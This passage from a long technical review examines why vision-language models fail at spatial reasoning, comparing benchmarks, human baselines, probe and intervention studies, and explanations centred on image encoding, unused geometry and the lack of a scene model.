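| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 7.79 m | 55.5% | 3 |

LLaVA gave the same number more than half the time, although the pairs ranged from objects in a room to distant points along a street. Bhat and Yamasaki conclude that such models rely on typical distances instead of measuring the scene. If so, their answers are stable because they reflect prior expectations rather than the scene's geometry.

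The comparison with ZoeDepth exaggerates the contrast, because VLMs tend to give round numbers while a depth network produces decimals. Rounding alone would reduce the number of different answers, but it can hardly explain why one answer makes up 55% of the total.

The researchers also compared the internal states of three models for pairs of views that had led to the same answer. In Qwen2-VL-7B the states differed, which they interpret as the model giving one habitual answer to many different inputs. But a model that measured the distance correctly from both views would also have different internal states, since the pictures differ. The repeated answers are better evidence, though they come from one task and from small open models, most of them several generations old.

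Consistency is more informative when the correct answer changes with the view, as it did when Deng and colleagues swapped the two images in a pair.

### How reliable the human scores are

BedBench's 30 volunteers, recruited through the researchers' own networks, scored 63.3% on the question about column height. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 77%, so a model could beat these people without using the images. Because each person gave only one response, the true human rate could be from about 46% to 78%. The volunteers could also go back and change earlier answers, while the models answered each question separately.

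A low human score can also make a model look better than it is. After adjusting for chance, GPT-5 scored 61.5 on the SITE benchmark and people scored 67.5, whereas on MMSI-Bench GPT-5 scored 20.1 and people scored 96.3. Cai and colleagues warn that the human score on SITE is unusually low, which is a reason to be cautious about their finding that GPT-5 matches people on some simple spatial tasks.

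Other human baselines overstate how accurately one person would score. MindEdit-Bench reports 87.9% for the majority vote of three annotators. If their errors were independent, each annotator alone would have scored about 78%.

### The gaps that survive

Shortcuts raise a model's score, so removing them would widen the gap with people. They are a problem mainly for claims that a model has succeeded. To explain away a gap, one would need something that lowers the model's score or inflates the human one. A convincing test therefore needs controls for both kinds of error:

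| Control | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Remove the images, and train a text-only model on similar questions | Guessing from wording and common answers |
| Shuffle the options or ask for written answers | Preferences for certain positions |
| Use views that change the answer, including quarter turns | Default answers and simple left-right swaps |
| State the observer's position and direction, and give people the same wording | Ambiguous frames of reference |
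| Allow long reasoning, and report unfinished responses separately | Scores that are low for technical reasons |
| Test enough people one at a time | Human scores that are too high, too low or too uncertain |

No benchmark described so far has all of these controls, but several gaps between models and people are too large for the missing controls to explain. By the estimate above, the best model on MindEdit-Bench, which includes imagined changes, remained more than 40 points behind a typical person even with step-by-step reasoning. The large gap between GPT-6 Astra Pro and people on *Same Space or Not* is also hard to dismiss, because the questions don't depend on the meaning of "left" or "right".

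The gap on combined camera movements survives for the models of 2025, because LoFTR's high scores show that the images contained enough information.

The ability to work out the view after a quarter turn varies by model and scene. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still show a gap in this ability, since they made many errors on SpinBench even when the prompt stated the original arrangement. Gemini 3.1 Pro's later success in CVT-Bench's simple scenes probably reflects a real ability to work out another view, at least when the model receives the objects' positions as text.

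Other results are weaker evidence of spatial reasoning, including the scores for turning a whole room in SpaceCast-Bench and those on the hard version of PURESPACE, where the answers may follow patterns that models can exploit. GPT-6 Astra's lead over people at naming camera movements is also weak evidence of geometric reasoning, since people's scores depend heavily on their training.

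## First explanation: geometry is lost when the image is encoded

On this view, a VLM answers spatial questions badly because the vectors that reach its language model no longer record where things are. Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models*, write that most VLMs treat images as "sources of semantic tokens, rather than as organized physical layouts". They attribute this to training encoders to match whole images with captions and to flattening the image into a one-dimensional sequence. In *Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch* (2026), they add that the failure is "not merely a data problem". Other researchers suspect the size of the image patches or the merger that connects the encoder to the language model.

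### Training on captions

Many vision encoders follow the design of CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with captions. At each training step, the encoder turns every picture in a batch into one vector u, and a text encoder turns every caption into one vector v. For picture i, training reduces the quantity

loss = −log [ exp(uᵢ·vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ·vⱼ/τ) ]

where the sum covers all the captions in the batch and τ is a scaling constant. The loss is small when the picture's vector is much closer to its own caption than to the others.

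Suppose a batch has 1,000 image-caption pairs, and one picture shows a lamp to the right of a table. The other captions are about dogs, football matches and plates of food. An encoder that records only "lamp" and "table" might give the correct caption a scaled similarity of 10 and the others 0, for a loss of about 0.04. Also recording which object is on the right would barely reduce the loss. If the batch also contained "a lamp to the left of a table", the encoder would give both captions the same score, and the loss would rise to about 0.72. But random batches rarely contain such close alternatives, and many captions don't mention position.

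The loss also applies to one vector for the whole picture, so no patch has a target of its own. Among other encoders, DINOv2 learns without captions, and AIMv2 learns to generate image patches as well as text. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured how accurately features of the picture's contents lined up with the right patches, and found scores of 0.927 for DINOv2 but only 0.201 for CLIP. CLIP's score rose when the researchers attached a larger language model, so the encoder was not the only cause of its low score.

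There is also evidence that caption training loses less geometry than this suggests. In *Sophon*'s tests, probes recovered direction about equally well from CLIP and DINOv2. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper, 2026) recovered rotations in the picture plane from caption-trained encoders to within about 3 degrees.

### Patches and projection

Judging depth can depend heavily on small differences in position. With the 1000-pixel focal length used earlier, a camera that moves 0.2 m sideways shifts an object 4 m away by 50 pixels and one 5 m away by 40 pixels. The 10-pixel difference is enough to tell which object is closer, but it is smaller than a 14-pixel patch. Deng and colleagues suspected that this hurts models on VRRPI-Bench.

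A patch's vector can still record where things are within the patch. A 14 × 14 patch has 588 colour values, and Qwen2.5-VL's encoder describes it with 1,280 numbers, so the vector has room for fine detail. However, training on captions may do little to make the encoder keep that detail.

The merger combines four vectors, which hold 5,120 numbers in all, into one vector of 3,584. It therefore cannot preserve every possible difference between the four, though it need not lose anything important if they repeat much of the same information. LLaVA, an older open VLM, keeps one vector per patch and expands it from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, so its projection has no such limit.

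*Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang et al., 2025) compared the vectors before and after this step. For each picture, the researchers found the pictures with the most similar vectors and checked how many of these neighbours stayed the same. At most 62% did in LLaVA, and about 10% in Qwen2.5-VL. The paper calls this a distortion of "local geometry", meaning the geometry of the vector space, not of the room in the picture. The change isn't always harmful. When the researchers used the vectors to find birds of the same species, Qwen2.5-VL's top match was correct 4.2% of the time before the merger and 10.7% after it.

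Flattening can also obscure the layout. In a grid 32 patches wide, a patch's right-hand neighbour comes one place later in the sequence, but the patch below it comes 32 places later. The last patch of a row comes right before the first patch of the next row, even though they are on opposite sides of the picture. A model that numbers patches only by their place in the sequence has to learn how the rows fit together. Qwen's row and column markers avoid this problem, so flattening cannot explain the failures of every VLM.

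### The same rooms in words and in pictures

If encoding is the problem, models should do much better when they receive a scene in words. *Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by letting models explore simulated homes with three connected rooms and four objects in each room. The model starts at a random position and can turn by a multiple of 90 degrees, walk to an object it can see, or observe what is within a 90-degree field of view. It decides when to stop, with a limit of 20 steps.

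The text and image versions use identical layouts. In the text version, each look returns a description such as "chair is front-left and near". In the image version, each look returns a rendered picture, and the model also gets reference pictures showing the unit of distance and the front of every object. After exploring, models answer 2,700 open-ended questions per version across nine tasks, such as giving the direction from one object to another, describing the view from an object's position, or placing all the objects on a map.

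| | GPT-5.2, text | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, text | Gemini 3 Pro, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions after the model's own exploration | 72.0% | 46.0% | 81.5% | 57.3% |
| Questions after a scripted tour | 83.9% | 57.1% | 86.7% | 60.5% |
| Facing direction of newly seen objects | 100% | 33.5% | 99.9% | 43.8% |
| Position of newly seen objects | 86.8% | 72.4% | 88.2% | 68.5% |

Three people each explored five homes per version and showed the opposite pattern, scoring 86.7% with text and 96.4% with images. The images therefore contained enough information to answer the questions.

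In the second row, a program chose where to go and look, so the scores don't depend on how well the models explored. GPT-5.2 has a higher text score, 90.4%, in the paper's main comparison, but that score comes from a more thorough tour than the one used with images. When text and images came from the same touring strategy, GPT-5.2 still scored about 27 percentage points higher with text, and Gemini 3 Pro about 26.

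The last two rows score maps that the models had to write out at each step. Position scores measure how close an object is placed to its true location, while facing scores count exact matches among four compass directions. GPT-5.2's 33.5% on facing is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The text evidently states which way objects face, since both models almost always got this right when given text. With pictures, they have to recognise an object's front and judge how it is turned.

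Poor perception doesn't explain all the errors. The researchers also checked whether a model's record of an object's position got worse after the model had moved on. The record held steady in only 56% to 62% of checks with images and about 68% with text, so models lose track of positions even when they have no picture to misread. When the researchers supplied a correct map, both models scored about 95% in both the image and text versions, so most errors arose while the models were building the map.

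### Beliefs that outlast the evidence

In another test, the researchers moved or turned four objects after the model had explored. The model kept its record of the first visit, explored again and had to identify what had changed. The first two rows below give F1 scores.

| | GPT-5.2, text | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, text | Gemini 3 Pro, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying objects that had turned | 97.9% | 14.3% | 98.7% | 23.9% |
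| Identifying objects that had moved | 98.4% | 68.0% | 98.8% | 82.5% |
| Turned objects still given their old direction | 5.5% | 68.9% | 7.9% | 51.1% |

Zhang, Huang and colleagues call the persistence of old answers "belief inertia" and interpret it as a failure to overwrite memory. For facing direction, the models may instead have failed to detect the change. A model that can't tell which way a chair faces gets no evidence that its first answer is out of date. It might also misread the chair in the same way on both visits. Either would produce a high score in the last row, even if the model could overwrite its memory.

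The results for moved objects are better evidence of inertia, because models perceive position fairly well. The score measures how strongly a model's errors point back towards the object's old location, and unbiased errors average zero. GPT-5.2 scored 34.7 with images and 12.5 with text, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.4 and 5.7, so old positions influenced the new answers in both versions, but more strongly with images.

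### Pictures, boxes and stated relations

CVT-Bench tests whether models can work out how a scene would look from another angle, and it presents the scene in three ways. The first is the picture. The second replaces the picture with a list of objects and the coordinates of a box around each one in the image. The third, a scene graph, adds to that list how the objects are related in the original view, such as which is in front. The table gives F1 for synthetic scenes, then real rooms, with one scene per prompt.

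| Model | Picture | Boxes | Scene graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.2 / 82.9% | 92.5 / 82.7% | 89.6 / 85.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.3 / 74.3% | 86.1 / 77.4% | 82.9 / 77.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.0 / 62.9% | 74.5 / 68.4% | 76.0 / 70.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 OS | 71.8 / 62.8% | 85.2 / 73.3% | 85.9 / 76.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 73.3 / 61.6% | 86.1 / 71.7% | 82.4 / 77.8% |

Replacing the picture with boxes raised the average by 6.8 points on synthetic scenes and 5.8 on real ones. The two Qwen models gained the most, at 10 to 13 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained nothing and did best with pictures on the synthetic scenes, so encoding does not seem to limit its performance on simple scenes.

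The scene graph is the more revealing format for quarter turns because it includes both the left-right and the front-back relations, and the model only has to exchange them correctly. Yet Vellamcheti and colleagues found that quarter turns remained harder than half turns in all three formats. Loss of geometry in the encoder cannot explain errors that models make without using the encoder.

### What a text version cannot show

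The text version in *Theory of Space* names each visible object and gives its approximate direction and distance. From a picture, the model has to find the object, recognise it and estimate how far away it is. With text, the model therefore doesn't have to see the scene or reconstruct its layout. CVT-Bench's boxes help less, because they are flat and the model still has to infer depth from their size and height in the picture.

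A large gap between text and images therefore has several possible explanations. The encoder may have lost the geometry, or the language model may have received it and failed to use it. Language models also get far more training on sentences about space than on image vectors.

The text score also doesn't show what a model could do with perfect vision, because a description leaves things out. *Geometric Encoding for Spatial Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced the video frames in VSI-Bench with a text record of the scene's geometry. Models got better at estimating numbers but worse at the multiple-choice questions, and did best when they had both the frames and the text.

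### Replacing the encoder

A more direct test is to change the encoder while keeping the pictures the same. Alam and colleagues trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with different encoders, using the same language model and training data. SigLIP is a caption-trained relative of CLIP, and SigLIP2 adds some patch-level training.

| Encoder | CV-Bench, 2D questions | VSR, spatial statements | TopViewRS, maps from above | CountBenchQA, counting |
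|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 49.0% | 55.8% | 38.4% | 46.8% |
| SigLIP | 41.2% | 54.9% | 34.9% | 58.1% |
| SigLIP2 | 44.2% | 52.7% | 37.1% | 53.2% |
| AIMv2 | 46.6% | 56.2% | 33.9% | 73.9% |

The researchers conclude that encoders with patch-level training improve spatial performance. They say AIMv2 has the best CV-Bench score, but in their own figures CLIP is ahead on that benchmark and on maps. AIMv2's large advantage is in counting. Adding row and column positions raised all four encoders' scores on spatial statements by 1 to 4 points, but lowered their scores on maps.

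To isolate the effect of captions, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Data or Language Supervision*) trained CLIP, which learns from captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone, on the same pictures with the same architecture. When the encoders were used in VLMs, DINO was only slightly better on questions that depend mainly on vision, while CLIP was better on questions that involve reading text.

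These comparisons can also depend on how stable the training was. In *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026), a model combining DINOv2 with SigLIP scored 17.9 on locating objects in pictures, but 53.6 after the researchers stabilised its training. A poor result after swapping encoders is therefore weak evidence that the new encoder lacks spatial information.

None of these three comparisons reports scores for viewpoint change, so they cannot show whether such scores would follow the encoder.

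### Adding an encoder that estimates depth and pose

Experiments that keep the original encoder and add a second one come closer to testing this explanation. The second encoder is usually a version of VGGT, a network that estimates depth and camera poses from ordinary pictures. The fairest baseline is the same VLM fine-tuned on the same questions without the second encoder.

*GeoReader* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds camera poses to Qwen2.5-VL-3B and tests it on the 1,050-question subset of MindCube. *GT-VLM* (Xun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds VGGT features to Qwen3.5-4B and tests it on several benchmarks, including All-Angles, whose questions are about several views of one scene. *Make Geometry Matter for Spatial Reasoning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes GeoSR, a system that hides part of the ordinary image input during training so that the model has to use the added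 geometry. *Render to Reason* (2026) trains a model to predict what would appear where from a new viewpoint.

| System and test | Fine-tuned, no added geometry | Simpler ways of adding it | The paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoReader, MindCube | 68.6% | 54.7–86.1% | 89.2% |
| GT-VLM, All-Angles | 52.0% | 51.7–53.3% | 57.4% |
| GeoSR, VSI-Bench | 49.8 | 50.2 | 51.9 |
| GeoSR, videos with moving objects | 64.0% | 62.8% | 66.1% |
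| *Render to Reason*, MindCube | 39.8% | 37.1% | 41.9% |

GeoReader has by far the largest gain. Its base model scored 38.3% before fine-tuning. Practice on MindCube questions added about 30 points and the geometry another 21, bringing the score to 89.2%. That result relied on recorded camera poses instead of estimates from the pictures, but an existing design that uses VGGT features reached 86.1% without recorded poses. *Render to Reason* did not train on MindCube, and its differences are small given each score's margin of error of about 3 points. Extra geometry may help mainly when the model has also practised the type of question.

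The added geometry does affect GT-VLM's answers. When Xun and colleagues replaced it with geometry from a different scene, the model's VSI-Bench score fell from 67.4 to 63.5, almost exactly what the fine-tuned model scored without added geometry. A small set of vectors summarising the camera and the whole scene seems to be the most useful part for relating views. Without these vectors, GT-VLM scored 53.2% on All-Angles, little better than fine-tuning alone.

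These gains do not prove that the original encoder had lost the geometry, because the second encoder might only repeat information that was already there in a form the language model can use more easily. In GeoReader's experiments, the form mattered a great deal. A small network converts the camera poses into input for the language model. When the researchers trained that network only on the final questions, the VLM scored 54.7%, worse than with no added geometry. When they first trained it to produce input from which the unchanged VLM could describe the camera's movement in words, and then kept it fixed, the score rose to 89.2%.

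## Second explanation: the geometry is encoded but not used

On this view, the vectors that reach the language model contain the information needed to answer a spatial question, but the language model fails to extract or apply it. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Hidden in plain sight* that VLMs are "not effectively using visual information easily accessible throughout the entire model". If this explanation is right, a probe on those vectors should recover facts that the VLM gets wrong, and training the language model should help more than training the encoder.

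### Counting coloured blocks

BedBench shows the most striking gap between what a probe finds and what a model answers. Most of its 13 tasks use computer-generated objects made of 10 to 15 joined cubes, shown from two opposite sides. In one task, the cubes come in 4 to 12 colours, and the model must count the cubes of each colour. The answer is correct only if every count is right.

| | All colour counts correct |
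|---|---|
| People | 93.3% |
| Best of 16 models (Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning) | 7.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, cubes redrawn as separate flat tiles | 52.4% |
| Probe on the vectors entering Qwen3.5-27B's language model | 65.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B after fine-tuning of its language model | 68.6% |

The scoring marks an answer wrong if any one colour count is wrong, and an object has nearly eight colours on average, so the scores make the models look worse than their individual counts do. Even so, Qwen3.5-27B counted only 48.2% of the colours correctly. It also reported an average of 14.9 cubes per object, when the true average was 11.4. It may have counted cubes twice when they were visible from both sides, which would be a failure to relate the two views, but the researchers did not test this.

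The flat version shows that counting and reporting are not the main difficulty. It has the same number of tiles of each colour, but scatters them across one picture so that none touch. Most of the remaining errors came from calling one gold tile yellow. If gold and yellow count as one colour, Qwen3.5-27B scores 89.8% with the tiles and 6.0% with the 3D objects. The flat version removes hidden faces, the second view and the crowded layout together, so it doesn't show which of them makes the 3D objects hard.

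The researchers trained the probe on 800 other objects. Its input is the vectors that come out of the merger, so the information it used must have survived both the encoder and the merger. A similar probe on the output of Gemma 4 31B's encoder got 44.7% of the objects right, compared with 4.0% for the model itself. Simpler probes, which averaged the vectors of all the patches and learned from only 100 objects, never got more than 3.5% right. If the researchers had used only these simpler probes, they might have concluded that the encoders had lost the counts.

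The comparison between 65.0% and 3.0% is not quite fair, though, because the probe had 800 training examples and the model had none. After fine-tuning on the same 800 objects with the encoder and merger frozen, Qwen3.5-27B did about as well as the probe. The language model can therefore learn to read the counts from the vectors it already receives, and it may have failed originally because it had not been trained to do so.

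The fine-tuned model's trouble in naming the most common colours, mentioned earlier, is harder to put down to missing information, because it did much better when it received the counts as text:

| What the fine-tuned model received | Most common colours correct |
|---|---|
| The images | 35.0% |
| Its own colour counts, as text | 74.2% |
| The true colour counts, as text | 99.0% |

For objects whose colours the model had counted perfectly, it named the most common colours correctly 40.8% of the time from the images and 99.4% of the time from its counts. It could extract the counts and compare them separately, but it often failed to do both for a single question. In these runs it had to answer without written reasoning, so it could not list the counts first.

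The models that had not been fine-tuned were also inconsistent. Across twelve open models, direct answers about the most common colours matched the model's own counts for only 21.6% of objects, compared with 2.4% expected by chance. Reasoning did not remove the problem. In 42 of 44 annotated reasoning traces that ended in wrong answers, the model had misread the picture at some point.

### What a successful probe shows

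A probe can compute an answer that is not stored in the vectors in ready-made form. Similarly, a large enough network trained on the pixels of the original pictures would learn to count the red cubes, even though the pixels only determine that number and do not store it explicitly. The shuffled-label check described earlier does not measure how much of the computation the probe does itself.

One remedy is to use a very simple probe and compare it with an equally simple model that works from the picture. Dan did this with the CueClash scenes, which show coloured shapes on a flat floor. A linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums, recovered the objects' floor positions from the internal states of Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B about as well as the comparison model did from exact pixel measurements.

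When the two models had to draw the floor plan themselves, they compressed its depth, even though they had enough information to draw a better map. Relative to the width of the scene, their maps kept only 0.25 and 0.31 of the true depth, so two objects 4 metres apart in depth might appear about 1 metre apart.

But the same comparison doesn't show what kind of information the internal states held. They might have recorded only where each object touches the ground in the picture, and a probe trained on true floor positions could have learned to convert those picture positions into floor positions itself. In that case, the probe's success would show that the 2D measurements had reached the language model, but not that the model had worked out the 3D layout.

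Dan also found a case in which GPT-5.5 applied a rule in the wrong frame. The prompt listed the pixel where each object touches the ground and gave an exact rule, based on angles on the floor, for when one object is "between" two others. GPT-5.5's answers matched the rule applied to angles in the picture on 99.2% of questions. It still scored over 90%, because angles in the picture and angles on the floor rarely gave different answers on these questions. The prompt did not state how pixels map onto the floor, so GPT-5.5 would have had to estimate this. It seems to have used the positions in the picture without converting them into positions in the scene.

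### Models compared with their own encoders

Fu and colleagues compared four existing VLMs with the encoders inside them. All four used the same language model, Vicuna v1.5, and their developers had trained only the layers connecting the encoder to the language model. Any difference between a VLM and its encoder therefore arose after encoding.

Three of the six tasks involve 3D scenes or several views. In the matching task, one picture has a marked point, and the model picks the same point from four options in a second picture with different lighting or a different viewpoint. In the depth task, it picks the closer of two objects. In the odd-one-out task, it picks the picture that shows a different object from the rest. The table gives the score read directly from the encoder, then the VLM's score, then the VLM's score with a blank picture.

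| Encoder | Matching points | Closer object | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 81.9 / 17.0 / 25.1% | 88.7 / 65.3 / 59.7% | 59.8 / 31.5 / 31.1% |
| SigLIP | 63.2 / 24.6 / 24.0% | 84.0 / 66.3 / 61.2% | 58.7 / 32.0 / 30.7% |
| CLIP | 53.2 / 18.1 / 24.5% | 85.2 / 62.3 / 61.8% | 50.3 / 32.8 / 30.7% |

The VLMs did little better with the pictures than with a blank image, and sometimes did worse. DINOv2 was the best encoder on all three tasks but did not produce the best VLM on any of them. That may be one reason replacing the encoder, as Alam and colleagues did, has had mixed results.

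For matching and for the odd one out, Fu and colleagues chose the point or picture by how similar the encoder's vectors were. They trained no probe, so the objection that a probe learns the task does not apply. The depth readout did need a small trained network. In the matching task, the direct readout had an advantage because the researchers gave it the locations of the marked points, while the VLM had to find the points and read their labels before comparing them.

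Fu and colleagues then looked for the step at which the VLMs went wrong. The direct readout still worked on vectors from most layers of the language model, so the information had not been lost. Adding vectors to the prompt and training them on 1,000 examples helped only slightly. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned one part of the VLM at a time on 5,000 examples, with the same number of trainable parameters each time. Training the language model usually helped more than training the encoder or the connecting layers, though it did little for the odd-one-out task.

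These VLMs are old and weak by the standards of late 2026, and they were trained on single pictures, which may have put them at a disadvantage in tasks with several. But the researchers found similar gaps in the more widely used Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) also reports that image vectors inside the language model can be used to match points across pictures. Those vectors became more useful for separating objects from their surroundings through the first two-thirds of the layers, then much less useful.

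*Grid2Matrix* tests a simpler ability, copying a coloured grid into a table of numbers. With three colours, guessing gets a third of the cells right. Qwen3-VL-8B got 71.2% of cells right on a 4 × 4 grid and 35.0% on a 12 × 12 grid, while a probe on its encoder got every cell right even on a 32 × 32 grid. Newer commercial models failed on larger grids. Gemini 3 Flash copied 97.3% of the 9 × 9 grids perfectly but none of the 20 × 20 ones.

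Two features of this test weaken the evidence that the language model is at fault. The probe used vectors from before the merger, so the merger could have lost some of the detail. The models also had to write 144 numbers in the right order to fill a 12 × 12 grid. The open models made more errors towards the right and further down, as one would expect if they lost their place while writing.

Comparing model sizes gives better evidence. Qwen3-VL-32B was much more accurate than Qwen3-VL-8B, although both use an encoder of the same type and size. The larger model must have made better use of similar image features.

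### Why available information may go unused

The language model may extract the right answer and then replace it with a more familiar one. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used pictures altered so that the correct count differs from the usual one, such as an animal with an extra leg. Probes read the count at each layer, from the position where the model prepares its answer. Among errors where a Qwen model gave the usual count, the probe clearly ranked the correct count first at an earlier layer in 49.8% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

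Models also give habitual answers to spatial questions. In OR-Bench, for example, three open models answered 0, 90 or 180 degrees for almost every rotation. These habitual answers may override visual information in the same way, but the probes in this study covered only counts.

Another possibility is that VLMs handle visual information best when they can name it. According to *VLMs Need Words* (2026), models are much better at matching things that have names than things that don't, even when probes find enough information to match both. Teaching the models made-up names for new shapes removed much of the difference. This might help explain why a VLM can identify a chair more easily than the angle it stands at, since few angles have everyday names.

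A model may also convert depth into the letter of the correct option before it answers. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined the last position before the answer in a question about which of two objects is closer. On rendered scenes, probes at that position could barely predict which object was closer, but they identified the letter of the correct option with up to 91.3% accuracy in a Qwen model. A probe for the closer object alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that the information was missing. Even so, the models did not always choose the correct letter.

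### Where attention falls

A language model's attention determines how much each token draws on each of the others. If a model attends to the wrong part of the picture, the vectors for the relevant part may have little effect on its answer. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) found that attention in LLaVA-1.5 was scattered during spatial questions, and suggested that the image vectors were so large that they overwhelmed the signals marking their positions. Scaling down the image vectors made attention more focused and improved the answers. This supports the explanation, although the change could also have helped in other ways.

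Other studies changed attention more directly. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) used masking to emphasise the regions that a model's deeper layers attended to. This raised accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without any training, so the models had apparently attended to useful evidence without fully using it. *Attention in Space* (2026) examined attention heads, the units that each compute their own pattern of attention. Few specialised in spatial tasks, and boosting those few improved spatial reasoning.

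Fu and colleagues found that fine-tuning the language model on matching tasks made its early layers attend more to the marked points. Training the encoder or the connecting layers did not consistently have this effect.

These results show that better attention can help a model find the relevant part of a picture, but not that the model can then work out how the scene looks from another viewpoint. When asked what the man in the background of a photograph sees, a model could attend to exactly the right pixels and still describe the scene from the camera's position.

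There is also evidence that language models can make up for weak encoding. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) disabled parts of the attention mechanism in three VLMs with CLIP encoders. When the image vectors contained less information about the surrounding image, the language model largely recovered the lost performance. The test concerned what things are rather than where they are in 3D, so it doesn't contradict the spatial results. But it is evidence against the view that language models are generally poor at reading images.

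### Changing the internal states

A probe shows that information is present, whereas an intervention can show that it affects the answer. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, tested this for an object's position in the picture. They asked ten open VLMs which quarter of the picture an object was in, and recorded the vector h at the word for that object. For each quarter q, they averaged these vectors to get C_q. They then pushed a vector from its true quarter towards another one:

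h ← h + α(C_target − C_source)

The constant α, usually 5, sets the strength of the push. The control was a push of the same size in a random direction.

In all ten models, the targeted push moved answers to the chosen quarter more often than the random one did. When the models wrote out their answers, pushing towards wrong quarters lowered accuracy by 8 to 21 percentage points in nine of the ten. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, accuracy fell from 74.2% to 53.6%. The models were therefore using this information. The push had almost no effect in the earliest layers, even though the vectors there already differed by quarter, so probing those layers would reveal little about what determines the answer.

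The effect also depended on the prompt. When the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step", the push no longer changed the preferred answer letter in eight of the ten models, as measured just before they began to write. A prompt to describe where the object appears restored the effect. The information was still there under the step-by-step prompt, however, since the same push lowered final accuracy by 13 to 16 points in three models that still answered reasonably well with that prompt.

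This experiment shows information being used. A result that Dan attributes to Zou and Marttinen is more relevant to the second explanation. They used a probe to read a model's internal estimate of depth, then wrote that estimate back into the vectors for the objects. This corrected some wrong answers about which object was closer, and Dan got the same result with the CueClash scenes. Because the depth order was already in the model and strengthening it changed the answer, this is the best evidence so far that a VLM can encode some 3D geometry and still fail to use it.

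*Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites work by Liao and colleagues showing that both probes and steering can overstate how much a model takes from the picture. Some interventions improve the score by the same amount when the picture is a grey blank, because they push the model towards likely answers instead of improving its use of the picture.

### Camera pose and unseen views

Most of this evidence is about things the pictures show, such as colours, counts, positions in the frame and which object is closer. A question about a new viewpoint requires a further calculation, which a model may get wrong even if it reads the picture well. The matching task is more relevant because some of its pairs show a scene from two viewpoints. But in each pair, a single mapping relates the whole of one picture to the other, which is only possible if the scene is flat or the camera rotated without changing position.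 The task therefore doesn't test whether a model can use parallax.

In *Parsing Visual Latents for Multimodal Spatial Reasoning* (2026), researchers used VGGT to estimate how the camera had moved between photographs, then described these movements to a VLM in sentences. On four types of question about cameras, accuracy rose only from 31.4% to 35.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy was 50.6% with the paper's own method, LatentParse, which writes a report for the VLM based on an encoder's internal features.

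The difference is surprising for the questions about camera motion, because the sentences state how far the camera turned and in which direction it moved, yet the VLM scored 51.4% with them and 71.6% with the report. VGGT's estimates may have been wrong in some cases. But Deng and colleagues correctly told models how an object had shifted in the picture, and most still got the camera's movement wrong. Both results suggest that models have trouble applying geometric information even when it is stated in words. Neither shows that the VLM's own encoder had captured the pose, since the information came from outside the model.

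*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) provides the most direct evidence for imagined changes. The researchers showed models a picture of a string of characters and asked them to predict how the string would read after the picture was rotated. As a model prepared its answer, its internal state became similar to its state when shown the rotated picture. But when the researchers converted the states into scores for possible words, the original string tended to score highest. The model may have partly worked out the rotation and then given the unrotated answer, much as VLMs often answer from the camera's position when the question specifies another. However, similar states do not prove that the model had the full answer, and the result may not extend to three-dimensional scenes because a string of characters is flat.

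A failure to read image vectors cannot explain errors on questions that have no image. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), models read a description of a series of turns and had to keep track of the changing viewpoint. Both VLMs and text-only language models generally did poorly.

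## Third explanation: models have no scene model they can transform

A VLM might encode and read each picture well but never combine the pictures into one record of the scene. In *MindJourney*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) write that VLMs "perceive 2D images but lack an internal model of 3D dynamics".

If a vision-language model had a scene model, it would work out each object's position p once. It could then answer questions about any viewpoint with the same formula, p′ = Rᵀ(p − t), and if a lamp moved, it would only need to change the lamp's position. Without a scene model, it has to work out how the pictures relate again for every question, and its answers may contradict one another, as GPT-4 Turbo's did about the minifigure and the dog.

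If this explanation is right, models should do better when they receive a scene model or the means to build one. Researchers have tried giving them maps, extra views, 3D data, camera parameters and generated pictures of unseen views.

### A map in place of the pictures

Wang and colleagues ran the simplest version of this test with Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the 1,050-question subset of MindCube. Their map described the scene from above in writing, giving the position and orientation of each object and camera. Guessing would score about 33%.

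| What the model received | What it wrote | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Answer only | 37.8% |
| Pictures and one in-between view | Answer only | 37.9% |
| Pictures and two in-between views | Answer only | 37.8% |
| Correct map, no pictures | Answer only | 32.0% |
| Pictures | Reasoning, then answer | 40.5% |
| Pictures | Its own map, then reasoning and answer | 41.3% |
| Correct map, no pictures | Reasoning, then answer | 41.4% |

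Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the last three rows are effectively equal. The in-between views made no difference, and free-form reasoning gave a small gain at best.

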